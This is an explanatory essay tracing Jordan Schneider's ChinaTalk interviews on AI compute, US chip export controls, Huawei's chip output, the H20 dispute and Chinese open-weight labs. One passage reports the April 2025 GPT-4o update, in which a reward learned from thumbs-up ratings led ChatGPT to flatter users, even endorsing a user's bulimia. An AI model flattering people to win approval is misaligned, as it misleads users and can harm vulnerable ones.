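# Jordan Schneider's ChinaTalk interviews with AI and chip experts

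## ChinaTalk and its first lessons on computing power, 2022–2023

ChinaTalk is a podcast and newsletter about China and technology. Its founder and editor-in-chief, Jordan Schneider, previously worked at the short-video company Kwai, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, according to the biography under his *AI Compute 101* (2023) on the legal website Lawfare. Since early 2023 he has interviewed people who study chips or build AI models, and the conversations keep returning to the American attempt to slow Chinese AI by limiting the chips that China can buy.

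Schneider's main repeat guests have been Lennart Heim, Dylan Patel and Nathan Lambert. Heim, who works on computing power and policy, was a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in February 2023. GovAI's *Lennart Heim* lists a later post at RAND, a policy research organisation. Patel analyses chips at the research firm SemiAnalysis, as he did in 2023. Lambert, who trains open models, worked at the AI company Hugging Face in early 2023. He moved that October to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and left in 2026, as he recounts in *Farewell Ai2* in his newsletter, Interconnects. He now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open AI research, according to the newsletter's front page, *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*.

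Transcripts offer only some signs of how much Schneider learns from his guests. He may credit a guest, repeat a guest's argument later as his own, or disagree, which at least shows that he thought the argument worth answering. The first credit on record went to Heim. In February 2023, Schneider told listeners that he had spent weeks on Heim's reading list about computing power, and said, "now I feel like a smart person all of a sudden".

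### The terms and the first rules

Heim studies *compute*, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. To train a model, developers use thousands of chips to adjust its internal numbers on large amounts of data over weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. Chips need quick access to the model's numbers, especially for inference, so manufacturers stack high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a type of fast memory, beside the processor. A developer can keep the trained numbers private and sell access to the model, or release it as an open-weight model by publishing the numbers so that anyone can download and run it.

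Export controls are US rules that require a licence to sell certain chips and chipmaking tools to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issued the relevant rules on 7 October 2022. They covered both finished high-performance chips that can train the most advanced models and the equipment for making such chips.

The chip limits had a gap, which Patel explained a year later in Pagoda Capital News's *New Export Controls!* (2023), a ChinaTalk transcript. BIS had set limits on how fast a chip computes and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The second matters because a large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which must constantly pass results to each other. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits, so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by reducing just one of the two speeds.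 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, slowed the links on its A100 and H100 and sold the altered versions in China as the A800 and H800. Intel adapted its Gaudi chip for the same purpose. According to Patel, Nvidia's shipments to China stopped for only one quarter.

Schneider already knew about this in February 2023. He paraphrased Nvidia as saying that the retooled chip was 97% as good and that the company would lose few sales. He expected the workaround to stop working within five years, because the export limits were fixed while the best chips kept improving, so each new version for China would fall further behind the original.

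### February 2023: Heim and Miller on compute

Chris Miller, who wrote the semiconductor history *Chip War*, co-hosted Schneider's interview with Heim. The first half of the transcript, Welch and Schneider's *AI Compute 101* (2023), begins with the "AI triad", which Ben Buchanan, then at the National Security Council, had popularised. In this framework, data, algorithms and compute are the inputs to an AI product or a national AI industry. Schneider asked whether data and algorithms might get so good that compute would stop being the limit.

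Heim would not rank compute, data and algorithms by importance. He argued that somebody should study compute, even if it is only one of three inputs, because nobody can do AI without processors. He volunteered evidence against the view that only scale matters, citing a colleague's finding that better algorithms had contributed about as much as more compute in image recognition. He also thought that high-quality text might run out.

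One advantage of compute is that researchers can count it. Heim and his colleagues had estimated how many arithmetic operations went into training each of the leading systems, and found that the figure had doubled about every six months for ten years. The number of transistors on a chip doubles much more slowly, about every two years, an observation known as Moore's Law. Over two years, then, training compute doubles four times, growing 16-fold, while the number of transistors only doubles. Even if chips get twice as good at the same price, developers can only get the remaining factor of eight by paying for more chips or longer runs.

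An eightfold rise every two years is about 2.8-fold a year. Heim had estimated that training PaLM, a large language model from Google, would have cost $9–14 million at cloud prices. That covered one successful run, but not the experiments before it or the cost of serving users afterwards. If the cost started at $10 million and rose eightfold every two years, a training run would pass $1 billion in about four and a half years. Heim thought the trend had to break at some point, since a single run would eventually cost 1% of US GDP and he doubted that anyone would pay that. "Yeah, but what if it's just the sickest model?" Schneider asked. He said he was joking, but then described a race in which governments would have to put in tens of billions of dollars. Miller said $1 billion was not much for a big technology company.

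The trend has held up better than Heim's caution in early 2023 suggested. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), from the research group where Heim also worked in 2023, puts growth in training compute for the leading language models at 5-fold a year since 2020, which means it doubles every 5.2 months. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Heim's point about money also holds, since Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in compute since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller share to better hardware.

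Schneider had taken something else from the reading list, where several studies seemed to him to show diminishing returns once a run cost more than $10–20 million. He could also imagine a new algorithm that would repay a billion dollars of compute, and he thought investors would fund it. He was right about the investors. The AI company Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. This spending doesn't prove that the returns were there, but companies have not acted as if returns ran out at $20 million.

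Schneider disagreed with Heim mainly about who would make the progress. When Heim remarked that a system needing 10% less compute saves a business a lot of money, Schneider answered that it didn't save that much. He said OpenAI had dozens of excellent engineers, but when the image generator Stable Diffusion was released openly, "the entire internet" worked on improving it, and within months it ran on an iPhone. He wondered whether a rich lab's ability to spend a million or two on a training run would matter much against a rival with less money and far more brainpower.

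Heim partly agreed, but he distinguished running a model from training one, which Schneider had conflated. Volunteers had made Stable Diffusion cheaper to run, but training needs orders of magnitude more compute. He said anyone who tried it on a laptop would be waiting until the heat death of the universe. He also suspected that only ten or so people did most of the work on the open project. Heim's argument is the stronger one. Many contributors can shrink and adapt a model once it exists, but somebody has to pay for the training run that creates it. The strong open-weight models of later years, many of them Chinese, came from organisations that could afford one.

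Schneider and Heim had the same disagreement over universities. Washington was then debating a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics and small companies access to compute. Schneider proposed handing out credits for Amazon's cloud service instead, arguing that a federal version of it would be bad and that a single chip under each researcher's desk would solve nothing. Heim accepted the worry about a federal project, but said researchers would need engineers as well as credits to train a large model, because coordinating thousands of chips is an academic discipline of its own. A team that does it badly can spend $10 million where $1 million would have been enough.

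Heim also worried about what would happen if the scheme worked. Publicly funded researchers would then be building powerful models, and many would release them openly out of habit. Heim had been "a huge fan of open source my whole lifetime" but was now arguing somewhat against it, because more capable models could do more harm in the wrong hands and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. He and his colleague Markus Anderljung were recommending structured access, in which researchers send queries to a model through an interface while its owner keeps the model itself. He did not think the danger was large yet. He was definite only that the researcher who trained a model should not be the one to decide whether to release it, and he conceded that people might call this undemocratic. Schneider did not press him on it.

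### Can anyone smuggle enough chips?

The second half of the interview, Welch and Schneider's *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations* (2023), explains why governments are interested in compute. Two people can use the same dataset or algorithm at once, and a thief can copy either in seconds, but a chip running one person's program is unavailable to anyone else and cannot be downloaded. *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), recorded that June, gives a longer version of the argument and adds that advanced chips come from very few suppliers. The host, Rob Wiblin, objected that controls on chips might work for only a decade or two, because algorithms keep getting more efficient and a dangerous model therefore needs less and less compute. This may be the most serious difficulty with the argument.

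Schneider had a simpler objection: "But you can still steal physical things." Nvidia sold its best chips in huge numbers, and he did not think it would be very hard to divert some of them to a server farm in Guizhou, in south-west China. Heim mentioned a woman whom Chinese customs had caught with chips in a fake pregnancy bump, to show how little one courier can carry. Schneider replied that she was dodging import tax, which has little to do with what a state could organise, and that cocaine crosses every border.

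Miller thought the comparison between chips and cocaine failed. He argued that cocaine ends up with a million consumers, while AI chips end up in perhaps a hundred data centres large enough to see from space, so investigators have few final customers to track and the job is manageable. Schneider countered that the chips could pass through thousands of resellers on the way, and that knowing where they had ended up would help only if America were prepared to bomb the building. Heim then turned to renting chips abroad through the cloud, which requires no smuggling.

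By October 2023, Schneider had changed his view. Patel told him that some contraband would get through but not "billions of dollars worth every quarter". Schneider had just brought up Russia's success at obtaining forbidden manufacturing tools, but he still agreed that re-exports on the scale needed for a model like "GPT-6" seemed unlikely. His view in February was probably closer to the truth. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports data from SemiAnalysis, Patel's own firm, showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. By comparison, the largest AI data centres today are only approaching one gigawatt each.

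### October 2023: the gap closes

After BIS revised its rules in October 2023, Schneider immediately recorded an episode with Patel, Doug O'Laughlin of the chip newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, and Jon, who makes the Asianometry videos on the history of technology. The episode, *EMERGENCY POD* (2023), was out on Lawfare by 18 October. Schneider opened by saying that it was irresponsible to record so soon and that the group's takes were "very much half-baked".

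The new rules no longer exempted chips with slow links. They set limits on performance and on performance density, the amount of performance per unit area of silicon. Without the density limit, a manufacturer could ship a powerful processor as several small pieces, each under the performance limit, for assembly in China. Sellers of chips just below the limits had to notify BIS and wait up to twenty-five days for an answer. The rules also applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so Alibaba could no longer buy through Singapore. Schneider liked that provision. But he complained that BIS should have seen the problem ten months earlier and told Nvidia not to waste its engineers' time on chips for China.

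Patel called the revision "near perfect" and doubted that anyone could make another chip for China worth having. O'Laughlin agreed, and called a restriction on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, "the killer". The warning that these views were half-baked was deserved on this point, because the 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth. Nvidia later designed the H20, a chip for China that fell just under the limits.

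Patel's best contribution that day was about inference, where memory matters most. Schneider had asked whether the rules affected training and inference differently. Patel said people are wrong to assume that weaker chips are good enough for inference. Running GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, took something like 96 H100s working together. OpenAI had trained it on about 20,000 chips, but Microsoft would need hundreds of thousands to offer its Copilot assistant to customers. By those numbers, a country short of advanced chips might still train a strong model but would struggle to serve it to many people.

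O'Laughlin concluded that, with foreign chips blocked, making chips at home was "the only viable solution China has". That turned the conversation to chipmaking equipment, where the guests thought the rules were much weaker. Engineers label generations of chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, and the 2022 rules were meant to hold China at fourteen. But SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could still import the 1980i, a machine from the Dutch company ASML that prints circuits onto silicon. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had used the same machine to reach seven nanometres. Patel had predicted in January 2023 that SMIC would do the same, and by October it had, in a chip for Huawei. O'Laughlin pointed out that 46% of ASML's sales that quarter went to China, against 24% to Taiwan, and that Chinese firms also take imported tools apart to copy them. Schneider proposed judging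 the new rules by whether equipment sales to China fell in the following quarters.

Three years later, Chinese chips are still weak and scarce. In June 2026 testimony at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, David Feith ranked Huawei's latest AI chip below Nvidia's H100 from 2022. He also cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Feith supports export controls and chose figures that suit his case. Even so, Huawei would have to produce many times more than that estimate before domestic chips could replace the ones China can no longer buy.

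## Chips, reasoning models and the case for export controls, late 2024–2025

By late 2024, Schneider was making the case for export controls himself. On 2 December, the day BIS issued another set of rules, he recorded an episode with Patel and Greg Allen, who works on AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. He began with data, algorithms and hardware, the three inputs Heim had explained to him in 2023. Heim had refused to rank them, but Schneider said that hardware gives democracies the best chance of a lasting lead over China, and that only aggressive government action can preserve that lead.

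Schneider thought the government was handling export controls badly. In the transcript *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), he gave the new rules no more than a C+.

### The December 2024 rules

The first of the rules' three main parts covered HBM. BIS had restricted exports of finished AI chips since 2022, but Chinese companies could still buy the memory and combine it with their own processors. Patel said that HBM made up roughly half the manufacturing cost of a chip like the H100. China bought about 30% of Samsung's HBM, and most of it ended up in Huawei's Ascend AI chips and similar products.

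The second part widened the foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Allen explained the original idea with the example of a German buyer, who cannot repaint an American missile and sell it to a country that America would not supply. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei on American machines. The new version covered nearly all advanced chipmaking machines, because it applied to any that contained even one chip made with American tools. Machines shipped from Japan or the Netherlands were exempt because those countries had their own controls.

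Finally, BIS added about 140 companies to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that American suppliers may not sell to without a licence. Patel and Allen were more interested in the omissions, which included CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and more than half of Huawei's chip plants. Allen found it baffling that BIS would ban foreign HBM and spare the Chinese company most likely to make a substitute. An official had told the *Financial Times* that the controls focused on advanced chip production. Patel replied that a plant already has most of its equipment by the time it produces anything advanced.

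Their main complaint was that Chinese companies had stockpiled equipment while the rules were being written. In October 2023 Schneider had proposed judging that month's rules by whether equipment sales to China fell. According to Patel, sales dipped briefly and recovered. Since 2022, China's share of the big toolmakers' sales had risen from around 30% to the high forties. Allen said that Chinese companies had bought three to five years' worth of machines, faster than they could install them. He blamed slow rule-making by BIS, which consulted other agencies, industry and allied governments, and managed one update a year. Schneider thought Washington could skip much of the consultation and threaten foreign companies with billion-dollar fines.

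Schneider also noticed that the HBM ban would not take effect for a month, and predicted that planes full of memory would fly to China over the holidays. Patel defended the delay because Samsung and others held older HBM that Nvidia no longer wanted. Schneider turned out to be right. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung sent 7 million stacks of HBM to China in that month, more than half of the 13 million China obtained in all.

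### Heim and Miller on inference

Heim and Miller returned three weeks later in *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, released on 23 December 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, had built a model close to OpenAI's best. Heim disagreed, for two reasons, with the many people who concluded from this that the controls had failed. First, the original rules had allowed chips such as the H800, and DeepSeek could stock up during the year BIS took to fix them. Second, controls take time to work. A leading model then needed about 20,000 chips, which a determined Chinese company could still find, but the shortage would begin to matter if later models needed millions.

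Heim said that DeepSeek had reportedly bought 20,000 A100s before the controls. The real number is probably half that. *Deepseek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), by NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute, puts 10,000 in the company's main cluster. SemiAnalysis, as reported in Heise's *DeepSeek*, also counts 10,000 A100s, but adds 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s from the grey market and 30,000 H20s. The total of 60,000 is much less certain, and NSDPI calls reports of 50,000 newer chips unsubstantiated.

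If the breakdown is roughly right, most of DeepSeek's chips did not predate effective limits, contrary to what Heim's argument suggests. DeepSeek had obtained the H100s despite the rules, and Nvidia only began selling the H20 in 2024. Both cases still support his broader point that the limits had many gaps. His argument better fits V3, which DeepSeek released three days after the episode and which became known for its low reported training cost. DeepSeek reported in its paper that it trained V3 on H800s, as Allen noted in testimony to Congress.

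The more original part of the interview was about inference. Developers had begun using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach models to reason at length before answering. The longer such a model works on a question, the better its answer tends to be, but this approach, called inference scaling, uses a lot of compute. Heim gave the example of a model that used to answer in one second and now takes ten. Chips handle many requests at once, but each request now occupies its share of a chip for ten times as long, so the owner can serve only a tenth as many users with the same chips or needs ten times as many chips.

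Heim said a company that can serve only 1 million users instead of 10 million collects less data and revenue, so it can buy fewer chips for its next model. He added that AI was starting to help with AI research, so a lab with ten times its rival's compute would in effect have ten times as many AI "employees".

Schneider had prompted this explanation by asking why inference scaling might "exponentially" increase demand, so he already accepted that it might. Patel had also told him in 2023 that serving a model to customers could take far more chips than training it. But Schneider himself drew the policy conclusion that inference scaling "makes the case for export controls even stronger", because, he said, countries would need much more compute for their economies and their defence.

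Heim agreed but added that algorithms keep improving, so a task that once took 500 hours of chip time might later take 100. If answers need ten times as much compute and efficiency cuts that to a fifth, demand only doubles. Controls therefore cannot keep any particular capability from China for good, as Rob Wiblin had objected to Heim in 2023, but they can limit how many people and programs use it at once. Miller saw that this changed the policy's purpose from the narrow security aim of stopping China from training a dangerous model to limiting inference, which affects the productivity of China's whole economy.

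### Cheap rentals and stolen secrets

Miller pointed out to his co-guest that renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States, which would be surprising if China were short of them. Either China had enough chips or its companies did not much want them. He thought weak demand was more likely, because Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had not raised their investment as Google and Microsoft had. The Chinese companies might have been afraid of a chatbot saying something about Xi Jinping, or still cautious after the government's crackdown on technology companies. Schneider added that Chinese investors had less money for speculative projects.

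Somala suggests another explanation in *Ban the H20*, a later ChinaTalk guest post. Many Chinese companies bought chips during a rush to build models in 2023 and then gave up, according to the post. Some of the "10,000-GPU clusters" they advertised were separate groups of chips in different places. Chips scattered this way are poorly suited to training a large model but can still run one, so China could have had both idle chips to rent and a shortage of good clusters. There were clearer signs of scarcity by September 2025. DeepSeek was deliberately serving its reasoning model R1 slowly to save compute, according to Patel and colleagues.

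Schneider raised the other objection. Heim had warned that a trained model is only a file, so a thief who copies it needs none of the chips used to train it. New algorithms leak too, and he said you could pick up valuable ones at the right San Francisco parties. He wanted AI companies to protect themselves against foreign governments. Schneider doubted that secrecy would work. Security clearances would keep out foreign researchers, many of them Chinese, and sealed teams would stop staff from learning from each other. He also brought up Salt Typhoon, the Chinese operation that broke into American telephone networks, and doubted that any organisation could keep all its secrets from China indefinitely. He preferred to steer American research towards methods that need a lot of compute, because a stolen idea would then be less useful to a country without the chips.

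Heim answered that companies could strengthen their defenses against outsiders while staying open internally, starting with the cheap measures. Neither persuaded the other. Inference scaling makes theft somewhat less damaging to the case for controls, because someone who steals a model avoids the training run but still needs chips to run it.

### Where are the chips, and who is using them?

Chips abroad were a more immediate problem, because an engineer in Beijing can use a data centre in Malaysia remotely. Heim said that the government had to find out where the chips are, who is using them, and what they are doing with them. Each question is harder to answer than the one before. An inspector can count chips in a building, but the building's owner may be renting them to a shell company, and even a known customer could be training almost anything. Heim thought that large American cloud companies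 could help most with identifying users, by checking their customers' identities as banks do. He used to ask job candidates how they would get round the controls if they were China, and was surprised by how few mentioned the cloud.

The Biden administration's last big rule dealt mainly with the first question. It came out on 13 January 2025, according to CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Heim explained it in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* with Miller, Patel and Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy specialist. The United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips freely, while China and other adversaries could not buy them at all. Most other countries faced a cap of roughly 50,000 H100s, though small orders were exempt and operators could exceed the cap if they accepted inspections and accounted for their chips twice a year. Heim pointed out that the rule did not stop Chinese companies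 from using chips remotely. Patel said ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was already a top customer of Oracle and Google. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### Patel on Huawei's systems

The controls' effectiveness also depended on how well Huawei could replace Nvidia. In the 19 April 2025 ChinaTalk episode *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Patel was impressed by Huawei's progress. Huawei's Ascend 910C was much weaker than Nvidia's latest chip, but Huawei had linked 384 of them across 16 racks into one machine, using about 6,000 optical connections. Nvidia's competing system fits 72 chips into a single rack. Patel said that Huawei's machine had two to three times the computing power and used 550 kilowatts, compared with 140 for Nvidia's. He thought the extra electricity use was acceptable because China builds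 power stations so readily.

His figures are slightly too favorable to Huawei. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) found in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, the report behind the interview, that Huawei's system did 2.6 times less computing per watt than Nvidia's. It uses almost four times as much power, so it is about one and a half times as fast.

Huawei had also needed foreign help. Each 910C contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and Patel said most of the dies came from TSMC, which was not allowed to make them. Heim had discussed the case in December, after the analysis firm TechInsights took a 910B apart and traced it to TSMC. He thought TSMC's engineers should have been suspicious of such a large die, since phone chips are far smaller. In September, Patel and colleagues put the number of TSMC dies at more than 2.9 million, enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs.

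HBM was the other foreign part. In April, Patel said Chinese companies got round the ban by buying HBM that a supplier had attached to a cheap processor and shipped as a finished product, then melting off the memory. He expected Huawei to increase production unless Washington tightened its controls on equipment, which he thought it should have done before it restricted the H20.

By September, his firm had concluded that HBM was the bottleneck. SMIC could soon make enough dies for millions of Ascends, but the 13 million stacks of foreign HBM were enough for only 1.6 million 910Cs, at eight per chip. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 chips. With unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips. Patel had been scathing about the December 2024 rules, but these figures were evidence that the HBM ban, though delayed,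 would hold Huawei back.

### The H20 dispute

In the August 2025 episode, Heim explained how Nvidia had exploited the lack of a limit on memory bandwidth. The H20 had only about a seventh of the H100's processing speed, but it had six stacks of HBM instead of five and could read 4 terabytes of data per second, compared with the H100's 3.4.

This makes the H20 a poor chip for training but a good one for inference. A model writes its answer one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip must read all the model's numbers and the stored data on the conversation so far, but it does fairly little arithmetic on them. If a model takes up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read it about 57 times a second and an H100 about 49 times, which limits each chip to that many tokens per second for one user. Somala reports a similar advantage for the H20, about 20%. He also says that chips typically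 use only 10% of their processing speed while generating tokens, compared with 30–50% in training. By that figure, the H20 still has just enough processing speed for inference, even with a seventh of the H100's.

The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once. The chip then reads the model once for all of them but does separate arithmetic for each, so processing speed matters again. Long answers increase the advantage, because the stored notes grow with every token and leave room for fewer users. Reasoning models write very long answers, so they made the H20 more useful.

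Somala called for a ban on these grounds in an article that ChinaTalk published on 7 March 2025. He agreed with Schneider that inference made chips more valuable, but thought the existing rules aimed at the wrong chips. He also feared that Chinese efficiency could outweigh America's hardware advantage. With a fifteenth of the chips and 30 times the efficiency, China could run twice as much inference as the United States. This is his weakest argument, because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies could copy them and run them on more chips.

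In April the Trump administration stopped H20 sales by sending letters to the chipmakers in which it barred them from exporting such chips. In July it said sales could resume, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of the revenue. Trump, who called the chip obsolete, said he had asked for 20% and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down.

Schneider brought Heim and Miller back for an emergency episode on 13 August. Heim disputed the claim that the H20 was obsolete, since no Chinese chip had as much memory bandwidth, but he was more concerned about how many H20s China could buy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia might sell China a million H20s, five times as many.

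Supporters of the sales argued that Chinese companies would stay dependent on Nvidia's software and that Huawei would lose customers. Heim thought this was reasonable but wrong. He said China would build its own chips anyway, and that a company has to switch software only once, as Google did when it moved to its own chips. Volkswagen's large sales in China had not stopped the rise of the Chinese carmaker BYD. Leicht makes a different case for selling in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, arguing that banning inference chips goes beyond the original aim of the controls and might provoke China, which is a bad risk for a country that is already ahead.

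Heim admitted that much depended on timing. Chips improve so fast that the H20 will no longer matter in five or six years. If AI is not decisive before then, selling the chip does little harm and earns money. But he thought AI might well be decisive within three or four years, so he did not want to take the risk.

Schneider mostly agreed with Heim. He doubted some commentators' claim that China would be less likely to invade Taiwan if it could buy chips made there, saying that AI chips would be "about the 12th thing" on a Chinese leader's mind. He was also annoyed that Trump had got so little in return, and suggested spending the 15% on drones for Taiwan or on more staff for BIS to track smuggled chips. When he remarked that Trump talked about the deal like a landlord, Heim replied that landlords rent things out, and that America could rent China computing power and cut it off in a crisis.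 In December Heim had worried that China could use chips remotely to get round the controls. Now he preferred remote use to selling chips, provided that an American company owned them and knew its customers. China will not let much of its data leave the country, as Patel and colleagues point out, which limits how far this idea could work.

### McGuire's count

Around the end of September 2025, Huang said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology controls at the State Department and the National Security Council, came on ChinaTalk to check that claim. In *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he multiplied the number of chips each side makes by the performance of each chip.

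Nvidia's best chip was then about four times as powerful as Huawei's 910C. According to its published plans, Huawei would release nothing better than the 910C until late 2027, when it would roughly match Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Nvidia planned a chip for 2027 that was 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei reportedly expected to make 600,000 Ascend chips in 2026, double its 2025 output, while Nvidia was making about 5 million chips a year.

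McGuire expected Nvidia to make 7–8 million chips in 2027. If all of them were its best model, Huawei would need about 200 million of its own chips to match their combined performance. Even if 30% of the dies worked and 75% survived packaging, making them would take 11 million silicon wafers, and TSMC uses about 17 million a year for everything it makes.

McGuire's numbers imply that Huawei produced 300,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000. Even with the higher figure, Nvidia produced more than 30 times as much computing power, if its average chip was five to six times better, as McGuire guessed. Schneider asked whether it was fair to count all of Nvidia's output, since it sells to the whole world. McGuire said that well over half of the world's compute was in the United States, so comparing only the United States and China would reduce the ratio but leave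 it very large. The count also leaves out the computing power that China buys, smuggles or rents, so it is a better measure of Huawei's production than of the computing power available for Chinese AI.

Schneider found the argument "very compelling". He also did not expect China to overtake the West in chips as it had in solar panels and electric cars, because those Western industries had been complacent, while Huawei was competing with "the flagship of global capitalism". He said that Huang's claim was untrue and that Huang knew it. McGuire agreed and blamed the new export policy, because if Nvidia may sell China only chips slightly better than the best Chinese ones, it has a strong incentive to exaggerate how good the Chinese ones are.

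## What model builders told Schneider about Chinese labs, 2024–2026

McGuire's count covers only how much hardware each side can make. To learn how good a model a company can build with that hardware, Schneider interviewed people who train models or build products on them. Lambert, who was then training open models at the Allen Institute, appeared on the podcast in May 2024. Schneider's episode notes in *ChinaTalk* (2024) list as topics OpenAI's new GPT-4o, open and closed models, and what Washington should understand about the psyche of Bay Area engineers.

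### How hard is it to follow the leaders?

The August 2024 episode, transcribed in Schneider and Hauser's *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (2024), dealt more directly with how quickly a company can copy the best labs. The guests were Alessio Fanelli, who runs a venture capital firm, and Shawn Wang, who runs the company smol.ai. They host the AI podcast Latent Space, which Schneider said had taught him "a ton of engineering". Fanelli spoke of Meta's Llama 3, which came out in April, as a future release, so the interview was recorded months before the episode came out.

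Schneider wondered whether export controls would make China a nation of "GPU poors", short of AI chips, by 2026 or 2027. He thought its companies might still trail Western labs by only a few months or years.

Wang thought ideas would spread easily. Engineers from rival labs know each other from school and talk at San Francisco parties, and California lets them move freely between employers. Heim told Schneider much the same that December. But Fanelli said that a lab also needs people who can run large clusters of chips. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, yet when the interview was recorded he thought they had only matched GPT-3.5. The founders of the French company Mistral, however, had left Meta and built a model better than Meta's for its size.

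Schneider then asked what a government would gain by stealing GPT-4's weights and reading OpenAI's emails for a few months. Wang said it would still lack the infrastructure, some of which Microsoft had built specially for OpenAI. Fanelli added that GPT-4 was already an old model, and that a thief might find enough chips to serve only 30,000–50,000 customers. He compared this to Soviet chipmaking, where engineers copied the products without mastering the process and soon fell behind again. Schneider gave a similar reason in December for favouring research methods that need a lot of compute.

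The guests were wrong about open models. Wang said that none came close even to the original GPT-4 and that the gap was widening. By the time the episode came out, Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, which Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts only 71 days behind the closed models. Wang was more perceptive about Chinese labs. He called DeepSeek "surprisingly good" and considered it, Alibaba's Qwen team and the makers of the Yi models on a par with the major American labs.

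### Schneider changes his mind about o3

In mid-2025, at the start of ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War*, Schneider told Lambert that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had not convinced him at first, but that using it had persuaded him it was "a seminal moment in human history". OpenAI's earlier research tool took about seven minutes to answer, while o3 searched the web in several languages and answered in 45 seconds, fast enough to keep up with his thinking. He said it was useful to him 75% of the time, up from 25%.

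Lambert said that for o3, OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as before and had let the model use tools during training. Earlier reasoning models had been trained on maths and code, where a program can check the answer. o3 had also been trained to search, so it might look at ten or fifteen websites before answering a question about a person.

Another use of reinforcement learning had just gone wrong at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, and within two days ChatGPT was praising almost anything, including a user's conclusion that bulimia was right for them. Lambert traced this to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI had trained a second model to predict which answers users would approve, and used its predictions as one of the rewards. That reward was easy to increase, presumably because people like praise, and it outweighed the others.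 OpenAI had no proper test for flattery. Some of its testers felt that something was off, but the company trusted its numerical test results, which looked excellent.

Schneider concluded that companies would soon use such methods deliberately to keep people hooked. "I didn't see it before, and now I see it so clearly," he said. Lambert replied that people had been saying this for years.

Lambert said Chinese labs were doing well six months after DeepSeek released R1. Their licences helped their models spread because they had fewer conditions than those on Meta's and Google's open models. But he had heard from medium-sized businesses that would not let anyone run a Chinese model on their servers, for fear of what it might do when it executed code. Sometimes an IT officer had simply said no. Lambert thought the gap between open and closed models was about as wide as before for these businesses,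 since Meta's Llama 4 had flopped and Google's open models were small.

In November 2025 Lambert wrote that some Chinese companies had started building open models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many came close to the best ones in six months (quoted in Willison 2025). The licences have since become less generous. According to Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), companies that sell access to Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, need a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue. The licence for GLM-5.3, from its rival Z.ai, requires a security review above $10 billion. GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, had no such condition.

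### Z.ai's account of itself

According to ChinaTalk, Lambert had compared Z.ai's GLM-4.5 to "another DeepSeek moment". In 2025, he and ChinaTalk analyst Irene Zhang joined Schneider to interview Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product. The podcast Cognitive Revolution republished the episode that December as *China's AI Upstarts*.

Li said that in 2024 Z.ai had concentrated on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two answers and pick the better one. Its models ranked between sixth and ninth. After Anthropic's Claude Code showed in 2025 that people would pay for AI that writes software, Z.ai shifted its effort to coding and to agents, which carry out tasks on their own. To build GLM-4.5, it trained three models and distilled them into one. About 100 to 200 people do the core work, many of them still PhD students, and team heads run experiments themselves. The company often releases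 a model within hours of finishing training it, which leaves little time to test the final version.

Li's first reason for publishing the weights was to contribute to research. His second was commercial, since American companies won't send their data to a Chinese company's servers but may run GLM on their own chips or through an American host. Z.ai had kept its best model closed in 2024, until R1 showed that a company could become famous by giving away its weights and still sell access to the model. Being famous in America also helps in China, because Chinese technology media follow what American researchers and executives say.

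ByteDance and Alibaba have more money than Z.ai and get first pick of job applicants because they pay more. They also have enough chips to work on video and speech as well as text. Li thought AI in general was facing a "wall" and still needed breakthroughs in model design.

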